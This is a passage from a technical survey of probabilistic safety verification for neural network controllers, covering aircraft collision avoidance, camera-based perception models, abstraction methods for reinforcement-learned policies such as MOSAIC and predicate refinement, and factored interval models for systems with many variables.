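| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Transition range above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Transition range above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Transition range above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Transition or advisory range above 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

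The threshold has to be small because the error accumulates at each step. If no outcome's range exceeds 0.005, sending outcomes to their worst cells adds at most 0.005 to the bound per step, or 0.2 over 40 steps. With a threshold of 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit of 4, which is too large to be useful. In practice the error is much smaller, since most cells are far from danger and have ranges near zero. Cells that have already reached the minimum size can exceed the threshold, so the argument doesn't cover them.

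Splitting on the advisory range made the calculation take four times as long but lowered the bound by only 12 per cent. Katz and colleagues suggest that the adaptive partition had already removed most of the policy error. Even the largest partition has about 5 per cent of the 236 million cells that a uniform grid of minimum-size cells would need.

### The collision bounds

For the full model, Katz and colleagues prove that the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0473 if both aircraft are in level flight at τ = 40 and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The bound is 0.0462 if only the aircraft receiving the advisories is climbing at 60 ft/s, and 0.0437 if both are climbing at that rate.

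Over all states at τ = 40, the bound is 0.0605. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast, one's own at 99 to 100 ft/s and the intruder, about 660 ft below, at about 78 ft/s. This cell is at the edge of the modelled range of vertical rates, and Katz and colleagues don't explain how the model treats an aircraft that would accelerate beyond 100 ft/s. They had to raise the advisory threshold gradually during the full calculation to keep it manageable, which may have loosened the bound.

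Much of the 5 or 6 per cent collision risk probably comes from the pessimistic pilot model. Katz and colleagues ran ordinary model checking on the lookup table with the same pilot model and found slightly lower probabilities. They also ran 1,000 simulations of the networks from various starting points. The proven bounds were never below the simulated frequencies and stayed close to them. Neither check gives a guarantee, because the table's probabilities rely on interpolation between entries and the simulations rely on sampling. Both suggest that replacing the table with networks added little risk.

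### What the guarantee rests on

The proof holds for one model of how pilots respond. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, the aircraft accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards, the wrong direction, at g/3 with probability 0.2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, to model a one-second delay. The intruder does not react to the encounter and accelerates at g/8 upwards, g/8 downwards or not at all, with equal probability.

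Katz and colleagues call the model conservative, and a wrong response in one second out of five is a severe assumption. But the model could greatly underestimate the risk from mistakes that persist, because it samples the response independently each second. A pilot who misunderstands an advisory may fly the wrong way for ten seconds, yet the probability of this in the model is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The model also uses the same response for "do not climb" as for "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more", although a pilot in level flight can obey the first by doing nothing.

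The method requires a finite list of possible accelerations. Each aircraft has three possible responses, so each step has nine outcomes, each with a known probability and a small set of reachable cells. The LiDAR robot's Gaussian noise has infinitely many outcomes, so one would have to divide the noise into pieces before using this update. Because the aircraft's accelerations are bounded, a yes-or-no safety analysis is also possible, and earlier work carried one out. However, that analysis classifies the system as unsafe if even one improbable sequence of accelerations ends in a collision.

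The model also treats the horizontal motion as a countdown with no randomness, and it checks the altitude difference only when τ reaches zero. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,000 ft/s are within 500 ft of each other horizontally for one second, so their altitude difference can't change much in that time. If one overtakes the other at 100 ft/s, they stay that close for ten seconds, and the bound doesn't cover a loss of vertical separation during the rest of that time.

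### Camera-based controllers

The number of cells and the number of corners that the informed split evaluates both grow exponentially with the number of network inputs. A greyscale image of 16 × 8 pixels has 128 inputs, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ corners, and a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels has 216,000 inputs. Katz and colleagues accept that their method will not scale to images.

A proof about a camera-based controller also requires a description of which images can occur, so faster verifiers alone wouldn't be enough. Almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise, and no equation gives the image that a camera will record from a particular position.

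*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by some of the same researchers, replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway centre line, the generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that stand for all other variation in the scene. The generator and the controller together form a single network with four inputs, which existing methods can verify.

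This required drastic simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes reducing the original colour images to 16 × 8 greyscale pixels and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof covers only the images that this smaller network can produce, so it does not apply if a wet surface or a low sun creates an image outside that set.

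Another approach leaves the images out of the model. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They divide the position into five classes and the heading into three, run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and count how often it confuses one class with another. In the model, these frequencies replace both the camera and the network. For example, TaxiNet put the heading in the correct class for 4,748 (67.5 per cent) of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight.

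The resulting model is small enough to check partly by hand. With the published frequencies, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight receives a command to turn right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. Two right turns in a row, which have a probability of about 0.01, would take the heading beyond the permitted 35 degrees. PRISM, a standard model checker, handles horizons of 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds because the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of TaxiNet.

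Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images does not change over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. The frequencies are also only estimates. None of the 2,101 images taken with the aircraft turned to one side led TaxiNet to report a turn to the other side, so the model gives that mistake probability zero, although the data rule out only probabilities above about 0.0014 with 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they left out the transitions they had never observed, and they could not complete the computation for horizon parameters above four within a two-hour limit.

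The model also draws each perception error independently, although consecutive images usually show the same taxiway in the same light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and builds a separate model for each. Pooling the two sets amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random at every step. Suppose a network errs on 10 per cent of bright images and 50 per cent of dark ones, and half of all runs are in the dark. The pooled error rate is 30 per cent, which gives a probability of 0.027 for three errors in a row. The true probability is 0.063 averaged over all runs and 0.125 in the dark.

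Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with two other gaps: the uncertainty of the estimates and the variation of perception within a cell. Their example is a car that brakes when its camera system detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. For 95 per cent confidence in 20 bins together, each interval needs 99.75 per cent confidence. Detection may be more likely at the near end of a bin than at the far end, so they then widen every interval by an amount derived from a smooth curve fitted to all the data. The result is an interval MDP, which PRISM can check.

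The guarantee holds only if the true detection probability varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does, which the data cannot prove. Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. In 500 runs that started at 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the car crashed 330 times. For every bin width they tried, the computed interval for the probability of safety contained the simulated estimate and its margin of error. An earlier method that used the raw frequencies never produced such an interval.

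The intervals are calculated from 181,000 images from 500 drives, or about 360 images per drive, and successive images from one drive look much alike. The formula treats the images as independent trials, so the intervals are probably narrower than they should be.

All these perception models describe the conditions in which the images were collected. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a test of whether the model still fits in a new environment. They first build an interval MDP from data, so their safety bound comes with a statistical confidence level. They then collect data in the new environment and compute, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

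In a simulated navigation task, this probability was typically between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment had not changed. It was zero in ten environments with a strong bias in the position estimates, where the success rate had dropped from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent or less. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller shifts because they could not classify them conclusively, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test detects a moderate change.

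Those figures are medians over all cells, but a safety guarantee for the new environment needs the intervals to hold in every cell at once. If they held in each of the navigation task's 576 cells with an independent probability of 0.75, the probability that they held in all of them would be practically zero.

Peper and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that must climb a hill, using a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. They report a success probability of at least 0.9991, but this is for starting states close to the goal and at or near top speed. To find the possible next cells, their program evaluates the controller only at the corners of each cell. Katz and colleagues run a verifier in this situation, because a neural controller can choose an action inside a cell that it doesn't choose at any corner. Peper and colleagues found that their model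 covered all the real trajectories they examined, but this doesn't prove that checking the corners is enough.

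## Reinforcement-learned policies: abstractions explored from the starting states

The methods for the LiDAR robot and the aircraft first divide the whole state space into cells. If the controller keeps the system near a small starting region, the system never visits most of these cells. A verification program can instead begin with the starting region and create abstract states only where the system can go. Researchers have used this approach to verify neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a controller is called a policy.

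*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise methods, which check whether a policy could choose an unsafe action somewhere in a given set of states, from multi-step methods, which follow the policy and its surroundings over time. Most of the tools it lists are step-wise. But a policy that passes every step-wise check can still fail over a long run, because small errors add up. Bounding the failure probability requires a multi-step method, and Marzari and colleagues report that these scale poorly.

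### MOSAIC: following boxes of states forward

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, an algorithm for controllers with faulty actuators. The network scores a finite list of actions, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. All the randomness comes from a fault model, not from the motion itself. The fault model gives the probability of each possible outcome when the controller tries an action. For example, an action may fail to execute, or a "sticky" action may execute twice.

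A program could compute the exact failure probability from a single starting state by following every outcome. With two outcomes per step, seven steps give only 128 possible runs. But a starting region contains infinitely many states, so MOSAIC follows boxes of states, in which each variable lies between two limits.

The method first splits the starting box into smaller boxes in which the network always chooses the same action. For each smaller box and each outcome of the fault model, it computes a new box that contains every possible next state. It then repeats this with the new boxes and stops at the horizon, or earlier if a box overlaps the failure region.

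The result is a Markov decision process. In each abstract state, an imagined adversary chooses one of the smaller boxes, and the fault model supplies the probabilities. The adversary can always choose the box that contains the true state, so the maximum failure probability over all its choices is a sound upper bound.

A cart on a line illustrates the calculation. The cart fails if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1. The policy pushes it 0.6 to the left if its position x is positive and 0.6 to the right otherwise, and with probability 0.2 the push happens twice. The cart starts with 0 < x ≤ 0.5.

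The policy pushes left from all these states, so the starting box needs no split. A single push leads to the box from −0.6 to −0.1, and a double push to the box from −1.2 to −0.7, which overlaps the failure region and therefore counts as a failure. After a single push, the policy pushes right. Another single push is harmless, but a double push leads to the box from 0.6 to 1.1, which also counts as a failure. The bound for two steps is

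0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

No starting state has a risk this high. A double push at the first step causes a failure only if the cart starts below 0.2, and a single push followed by a double push causes one only if the cart starts above 0.4. The true failure probability is therefore 0.2 for starts below 0.2, 0.16 for starts above 0.4, and zero for starts between 0.2 and 0.4. If we split the starting region at 0.2 and 0.4, the same calculation gives exactly these values.

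MOSAIC's refinement automates this by splitting any part of the starting region whose bound exceeds the required threshold and rebuilding the part of the graph that grows from it. It continues until every bound is low enough or the pieces reach a minimum size. Sun and colleagues instead cut a cell at its worst state.

To find where the network chooses a given action, MOSAIC adds a final layer whose output is negative exactly there. It bounds this output over a box by enclosing each undecided neuron's output between straight lines. If the upper bound is negative, the network always chooses the action in that box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, the program halves the box along its longest side and checks each half. Some boxes will always lie across a boundary between two actions, however small they are, so the program stops halving at a chosen precision. To stay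 sound, it must then allow every action that it hasn't ruled out in the remaining boxes, as Katz and colleagues do for the aircraft.

Katz and colleagues map each outcome to the most dangerous fixed cell within reach. MOSAIC avoids the error this introduces by making the box around the outcome a new abstract state. But new boxes rarely coincide with old ones, so the graph can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while a fixed partition has the same number of cells for any horizon.

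Boxes also introduce error. If fast pendulums tend to lean right, the possible states form a slanted strip in the plane of angle and speed. A box around the strip also contains states outside it, such as fast pendulums that lean left, and the next step of the analysis has to include them too.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a cart that balances a pole, which has four. Each policy was a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice. For a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum's graph had about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart's graph had about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

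For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound is zero, so no combination of faults can make the policy fail within seven steps. No method could prove this under Gaussian noise. For the cart, the bound is close to zero over most of the starting region but reaches 0.33 in a few parts (Bacci, 2021, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

Bacci also reports that verification timed out for every horizon beyond seven steps. The two outcomes per step explain only a small part of the graph's size, since a single starting state leads to at most 254 later states in seven steps. The rest comes from dividing the starting region and from splitting boxes where the policy's action changes.

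### Policies that choose at random

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to policies that choose their actions at random. Such policies are harder for an opponent to predict, and they can avoid getting stuck when two situations look the same to the sensors but need different actions.

In MOSAIC, the fault probabilities are the same in every state, so each transition has an exact probability. But a randomized policy might brake with probability 0.9 at one end of a box and 0.6 at the other. Splitting the box narrows this range but rarely removes it, so the abstraction has to be an interval MDP, in which the adversary chooses both the part of the abstract state and the action probabilities within their limits.

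The network gives each action j a score zⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Softmax isn't linear, so Bacci and Parker bound the scores first. For each action, they solve two mixed-integer linear programs to find its largest and smallest scores over the abstract state. They compute the upper bound on pⱼ from the largest score for action j and the smallest scores for the other actions, and swap largest and smallest for the lower bound.

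For example, suppose the first of two actions has a score between 1 and 2, and the second has a score between 0 and 1. The probability of the first action is then at least e¹ / (e¹ + e¹) = 0.50 and at most e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88.

A misprint in the published formula would make the upper bound unsound. For the other actions, the formula uses one minus the smallest score instead of the smallest score. In the example, this gives 0.73, which is too low if some state in the region has scores of 2 and 0.

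Even the correct bounds can be loose because they treat the scores separately. If the first score is always 1 higher than the second, the true probability is 0.73 everywhere in the region, but the computed interval runs from 0.50 to 0.88. With two actions, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Bounding that difference directly would give the exact range without requiring more programs.

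The printed soundness proof also needs a small repair. It lets the adversary use the upper bound for every action at once, although these bounds need not add up to one. If the adversary uses the true action probabilities instead, the theorem holds.

### Better shapes and better cuts

Bacci and Parker replace boxes with template polyhedra, regions whose faces may point only in directions from a fixed list. Boxes are the special case where every face is perpendicular to an axis. In the plane, octagons add the diagonal directions. Suppose the possible states form the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest box around them is the unit square, while an octagon can enclose the segment exactly. A custom template uses slopes chosen to match the boundaries of the policy.

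The program splits a polyhedron until no action's probability varies by more than a threshold φ within any piece. To choose a cut, it evaluates the network at 1,000 random points in the polyhedron. For each direction in the template, it finds the cut that best separates points where an action is likely from points where it is unlikely, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. It uses the best of these cuts unless one of the resulting pieces would be too thin.

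The random points also save time. If the action probabilities at these points already vary by more than φ, the algorithm splits the polyhedron without solving any mixed-integer programs. Sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because it affects only where the algorithm splits, and the final bounds always come from the mixed-integer programs.

To limit the growth of the graph, the program can also reuse abstract states. If a new polyhedron lies entirely inside an earlier one, the program links to the earlier one instead of exploring the new one. This is sound because the bound for the larger region covers every state in the smaller one. But that bound can be very loose for the smaller region if the earlier one is much larger.

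In one of the test problems, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. The policy can accelerate or brake the following car at 1 m/s². This car starts 3 to 10 m behind at a speed of 26 to 32 m/s, and it fails if it overruns the car in front. For a horizon of seven steps, the bounds were as follows:

| Shape | φ | Bound without reuse | Time | Bound with reuse | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
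| Boxes | 0.5 | 0.17 | 64 min | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 0.12 | 52 min | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Custom template | 0.5 | 0.16 | 48 min | 0.53 | 34 min |
| Boxes | 0.33 | 0.040 | 176 min | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 min | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Custom template | 0.33 | 0.038 | 113 min | 0.47 | 70 min |

The failure probability is at most 0.031, so the bound of 0.62 overstates it by a factor of at least 20. Octagons gave the lowest bound in every setting. The custom template did badly with reuse. Bacci and Parker suspect that it groups large areas together and that these areas eventually overlap the failure region.

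The other two problems were a bouncing ball and a pendulum with three actions. For the pendulum, the program bounded the failure probability at 0.057 over six steps in about 70 minutes. With a smaller φ or other shapes, it exceeded the three-hour limit.

In the ball problem, the policy decides when to hit a ball with a paddle, and it fails if the ball stops bouncing. From the larger of two starting regions, octagons gave a bound of zero over 20 steps, while boxes with reuse gave 0.63. The zero tells us little about the policy. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so if the true failure probability is zero, no sequence of actions can make the ball stop within 20 steps. A policy that had learned nothing would pass the same test. (If the published zero is a rounded figure, this argument doesn't apply.)

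Because the policy can always choose any action, each region has a successor for every action. Bacci explains that this branching makes the number of abstract states grow early and makes the program very unlikely to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. Bacci had used invariants to prove that policies that don't choose at random are safe for an unlimited time.

### Predicates and probabilistic counterexamples

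*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) refines the abstraction by examining why it appears unsafe. It studies planning problems whose state variables are bounded integers. Each action the policy chooses has a few random outcomes with known probabilities. If the model leaves some behaviour open without assigning probabilities, an adversary chooses the worst case.

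A predicate is a linear condition on the state, such as x + y ≤ 1. An abstract state is a list of truth values, one for each predicate, and represents all the states where the predicates have those values. For example, the predicates x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 5 give at most four abstract states.

The abstraction has a transition from an abstract state only if some real state in it can produce that transition. For example, an action with two outcomes might lead to abstract state A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. The abstraction includes this transition if the original abstract state contains at least one real state where the policy chooses the action, the first outcome lands in A, and the second lands in B. A solver designed for neural networks determines whether such a state exists.

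The two outcomes must come from the same real state. This avoids the weakness in Katz and colleagues' update, which allows each outcome to come from a different point in the cell. The adversary can still use a different real state each time a run enters an abstract state.

The algorithm begins with a single predicate, which separates safe states from unsafe ones. This abstraction is usually much too coarse, so the algorithm adds predicates by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It looks for a counterexample, a way the abstraction could violate the safety requirement, and checks whether the real system could behave the same way. If so, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, and the algorithm adds a predicate meant to rule it out.

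Without probabilities, a counterexample is a single path from a starting state to an unsafe state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that users had to supply the predicates in an earlier, non-probabilistic version of the method. Later versions found predicates automatically from spurious paths.

In a probabilistic system, a single path to failure may not be enough to show that the requirement is violated. Suppose the failure probability must be at most 0.25. In the cart example, a double push at the first step has probability 0.2, and a single push followed by a double push has probability 0.16. Neither path alone exceeds this limit, but together they have probability 0.36. A probabilistic counterexample therefore consists of an abstract starting state and a choice for the adversary in each abstract state, which together give a failure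 probability above the threshold.

To check a counterexample, the algorithm collects its paths to unsafe states, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the threshold. It then searches for real behaviour that matches these paths, which can fail in four ways.

| Why the counterexample is spurious | New predicates |
|---|---|
| The system could not follow one of the paths, whatever the policy did | Conditions that a state must satisfy for the rest of the path to be possible, worked out backwards along the path |
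| The system could follow the path, but the policy would choose a different action along the way | A condition that separates a state where the policy does choose the action from a state on the path where it does not |
| The system could follow each path, but no single starting state allows enough of them, whatever the policy did | Limits on individual variables that separate the starting states of different paths |
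| The policy would follow each path from some starting state, but the algorithm finds no starting state that allows them all | Limits on individual variables that separate starting states from which the policy follows the different paths |

The cart's counterexample fails in the third way. The algorithm might find that the first path is possible from x = 0.10 and the second from x = 0.45, but that no starting state allows both. It would then add the predicate x ≤ 0.10. (The method requires whole numbers, so the positions would have to be in hundredths.) States such as 0.15 and 0.45 would still belong to the same abstract state, so the algorithm would need further rounds.

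The checks that involve the policy take the most computation, so the algorithm runs them last. The last check can miss a genuine counterexample because it tests only one large group of paths. In that case, the algorithm adds predicates and continues. The system has finitely many states, so the abstraction eventually becomes exact, and the algorithm gives the right answer if it has enough time and memory.

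### Bounds from both sides

Each test determines only whether the failure probability is above a given threshold, so Vinzent and colleagues repeat the test to obtain an interval for the probability. They begin with the interval from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0. The highest failure probability in the current abstraction is always an upper bound. When the algorithm confirms that the policy can follow a set of paths from one real starting state, the total probability of those paths is a lower bound.

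The algorithm raises the threshold by 0.05 if the test shows that the failure probability exceeds it, and lowers the threshold by 0.05 if the test shows that it is safe. It keeps all the predicates it has found and stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If it runs out of time, the current bounds are still valid.

The lower bound is an advantage because a lower bound of 0.33 would show that a policy is dangerous, which MOSAIC's upper bound of 0.33 does not.

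The bounds also cover the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state, with no time limit. This probability can stay below 1, unlike under unbounded noise, because the system has finitely many states and may reach one from which it can no longer fail.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of problem and policy, using networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In one problem, the policy stacks blocks that sometimes fall onto the table, and it fails if too many are there. In another, it slides numbered tiles that may move to unsafe positions, and in the third, it drives a truck that may drop packages.

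The algorithm finished within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, it proved that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. In the other six, the intervals were narrow but the failure probabilities were still high, for example between 0.25 and 0.27. The lowest upper bound across all cases was 0.19. The experiments therefore show that the method can expose bad policies, but not that it can certify that a policy's failure probability is as low as 1 per cent.

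In ten of the 16 unfinished cases, including all four with the truck, the final interval ran from 0.1 to 1, so the upper bound had not improved. Network size had a large effect on running time. For four blocks, analysing three policies of the same type with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer took 18 seconds, 33 seconds and just over two hours, respectively.

The number of paths in a counterexample was often another obstacle. In eight cases, the algorithm had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of those runs never finished. Handling random outcomes made building the abstraction only slightly more work than in the non-probabilistic method, because each action has only a few outcomes.

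Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers: Storm, ePMC, Modest, PRISM and PET. These tools don't accept neural networks as input, so the researchers wrote each network as a chain of internal steps that compute the neurons' values. Three of the tools can't handle real-valued variables, so for those the researchers rounded the values, which may slightly change the policy. Every run exceeded the limits except one, in which Storm took 180 seconds on a six-block problem with 16 neurons per layer. The new method took less than 80 seconds on the same problem.

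The comparison mainly shows that writing the network into the model is a bad idea. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead runs the network outside the model checker. Its program starts from one state, uses the network to compute the action probabilities, adds all the possible next states and repeats. Storm receives only the finished Markov chain. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and that action leads to state B with probability 0.2, the program adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

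This calculation needs no bounds on the network, so it works for a network of any size. Gross and Spieker criticise both of Bacci and Parker's methods for scaling poorly with the number of layers and neurons. But their own method works only if the state space is finite and small enough to list, and it cannot cover a continuous region of starting states.

### What exploration saves, and what Gaussian noise takes away

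Exploring from the starting states leaves out the most states when the policy rules out many actions. Gross and Spieker compared the number of states their program built under a randomized policy, under a policy that always takes its most likely action, and with any action allowed. Their three problems were a chicken crossing a road, a player climbing a wall while avoiding falling objects, and an agent avoiding two moving obstacles.

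| Problem | Most likely action only | Randomized policy | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 123 | 496 | 496 |
| Climbing the wall | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 |
| Avoiding obstacles | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

For the randomized policies, exploring from the starting states did not reduce the number of states in the abstraction, as we would expect if every action has at least a small probability in every state. Ignoring the less likely actions reduces the work but can make an unsafe policy appear safe. In the climbing problem, the policy that always takes the most likely action never collides with an object, while the randomized policy eventually collides with probability 1.

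In a continuous space, exploration can give a much smaller graph than a partition of the whole space, but only for short horizons. MOSAIC stopped at seven steps and the ball example at 20, while Katz and colleagues covered 40 steps with a fixed partition and four state variables. Bacci compared MOSAIC with listing every state to three decimal places, but only for six steps, because listing the states for longer horizons took more than five hours. Exploration gives a guarantee only for the chosen starting region, so a different region may need a new analysis, whereas a partition gives a bound for every cell at once.

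The methods of Bacci and Parker require each state to have a finite number of possible successors. Gaussian noise violates this requirement. It can also move the system into any cell, so an exploration that followed every possible move would reach the whole partition in one step.

One remedy is to cut off the noise at some limit and count anything beyond it as failure. For a robot in the plane, cutting off the noise in each coordinate at four standard deviations adds at most 0.0009 to the failure bound over seven steps. But the remaining noise still has infinitely many values, so the program has to divide it into pieces. With eight pieces per coordinate, each step has 64 outcomes, and seven steps can lead to 64⁷, or about 4 trillion, boxes, compared with 128 for a sticky action.

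To prevent this growth, the program has to combine nearby boxes, for example by assigning them to fixed cells. The result is a partition of only the reachable part of the space. For the LiDAR robot, that may be almost the whole space. If its noise has a standard deviation of √3, four standard deviations are almost seven units, so even from a single point the robot can land anywhere in a square about 14 units wide after one step. Exploration still reduces computation if the noise is weak compared with the size of the space and the horizon is short.

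## Systems with many state variables: keeping the abstraction small and tight

If noise can carry a system anywhere in its state space, the abstraction has to cover the whole space, and the abstraction's size depends mostly on the number of state variables. With ten cells per axis, n variables give 10ⁿ cells. A plain interval model needs a lower and an upper bound for every ordered pair of cells, or 2 × 10²ⁿ numbers. At eight bytes each, they take up 160 kilobytes for two variables, 1.6 gigabytes for four and 16 terabytes for six.

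A grid with ten cells per axis is also coarse, since a uniform grid of the aircraft system's smallest cells would have about 124 per axis. Even at ten per axis, a quadrotor model with 12 variables would have 10¹² cells.

### Storing the bounds one axis at a time

Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, save most of this memory for systems whose noise acts independently on each coordinate. For a given current state, the probability of landing in a box is then a product with one factor per axis:

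P(next state in box) = P(x₁′ in I₁) × P(x₂′ in I₂) × … × P(xₙ′ in Iₙ)

Here I₁ to Iₙ are the sides of the box. For each start cell, the program stores bounds only for the ten intervals on each axis, which takes 20n numbers instead of 2 × 10ⁿ. Such an abstraction is called factored.

Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, give the general formulas. With k cells per axis and a fixed controller, a plain model stores 2k²ⁿ numbers and a factored one 2nkⁿ⁺¹. For k = 10, this gives:

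| State variables | Cells | Plain intervals | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 160 kB | 32 kB |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.6 GB | 6.4 MB |
| 6 | 1 million | 16 TB | 0.96 GB |
| 8 | 100 million | 160,000 TB | 128 GB |

The factored model still grows exponentially, because it needs a separate set of bounds for each start cell. The coordinates can depend on each other even when their noise is independent. For example, a controller may steer left or right depending on the robot's height, so the horizontal bounds depend on the whole start cell.

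In practice, the memory saving is also smaller than the formulas suggest, because programs can leave out most of the negligible entries. For a robot with four state variables and 30 cells per axis, the formulas give a factor of 6,750. Nazeri and colleagues stored both models this way and report 80 GB for plain intervals and 3.4 GB for the factored model, a factor of about 24.

The method requires axis-aligned boxes as cells, so it can't use the LiDAR robot's polygonal cells. If Gaussian noise is correlated between coordinates, a change of coordinates can make it independent, but walls that were parallel to the axes may then cut diagonally through the grid. Mathiesen and colleagues also cover noise that is a mixture of several Gaussians, such as a wind that blows either up and to the right or down and to the left. They build a factored model for each Gaussian and bound the mixture weights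 separately.

### Ruling out impossible distributions

Factoring can also tighten the bounds. Suppose the robot can move from a start cell to four cells: upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. From every state in the start cell, it lands on the right with probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and in the upper half with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying these limits gives the following plain intervals:

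| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.12 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Lower | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.12 to 0.32 |

If both cells on the right are unsafe, worst-case allocation assigns them a total probability of 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48, although the robot never lands on the right with probability above 0.4. The total is too high because 0.16 requires an upward probability of 0.4 and 0.32 requires an upward probability of 0.2, and no state has both. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that the plain intervals always contain every distribution in the factored model, and they give an example of a distribution that only the plain intervals allow.

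The factored model is harder to solve because the failure probability now contains products of unknowns, so it is no longer linear. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore work through the axes one at a time, solving an ordinary worst-case allocation at each step. In the example, the program first finds the worst vertical distribution for a landing on the left and the worst one for a landing on the right. It then uses these two results to find the worst horizontal distribution.

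This procedure lets the adversary choose the vertical probabilities after learning whether the robot went left or right. The resulting failure bound is sound but may be loose. Suppose the unsafe cells are the upper left and the lower right. The adversary makes the lower half as likely as possible, at 0.8, if the robot lands on the right, and the upper half as likely as possible, at 0.4, if it lands on the left. The bound is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, whereas the true maximum over the product distributions is 0.48.

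| Unsafe cells | Plain intervals | One axis at a time | Exact maximum of the factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Both on the right | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Upper left and lower right | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Mathiesen and colleagues prove that a factored model, which works one axis at a time, never gives a looser bound than plain intervals obtained by multiplying the same per-axis limits. The proof doesn't cover plain intervals computed exactly for each pair of cells, and these can be tighter. For example, a controller might steer right and down from one end of the start cell, and left and up from the other. If the probability of landing on the right rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as the probability of landing in the upper part falls evenly from 0.4 to 0.2, the robot lands in the upper right with probability at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The factored model allows 0.4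 × 0.4 = 0.16, because it lets both probabilities reach their maximum at once.

In the experiments, this loss was usually smaller than the gain. IMPaCT, a tool that optimises the transition probability for each pair of cells, gave a slightly better average success bound for one robot with two state variables, 0.890 against 0.889. For a heating system with four variables, the factored model's bound was clearly better, at 0.263 against 0.174. Neither bound is much use, since even the factored model left an average gap of 0.73 between the lower and upper bounds. The grid had only 1,225 cells, about six per axis.

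Ordinary Markov chains with a separate error bound need less memory per cell than either interval model. On a parking problem with two variables and a horizon of 100 steps, SySCoRe, which uses this approach, reached an average error of 0.029 with 90,000 cells and 29 MB. The factored model reached 0.020 with 2,500 cells but used 36 MB. For errors below 0.01, SySCoRe needed less memory. Mathiesen and colleagues expect the factored model to do better in higher dimensions because it needs fewer cells per axis, but they couldn't test this because SySCoRe's grids support only two variables.

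### Dividing the noise instead

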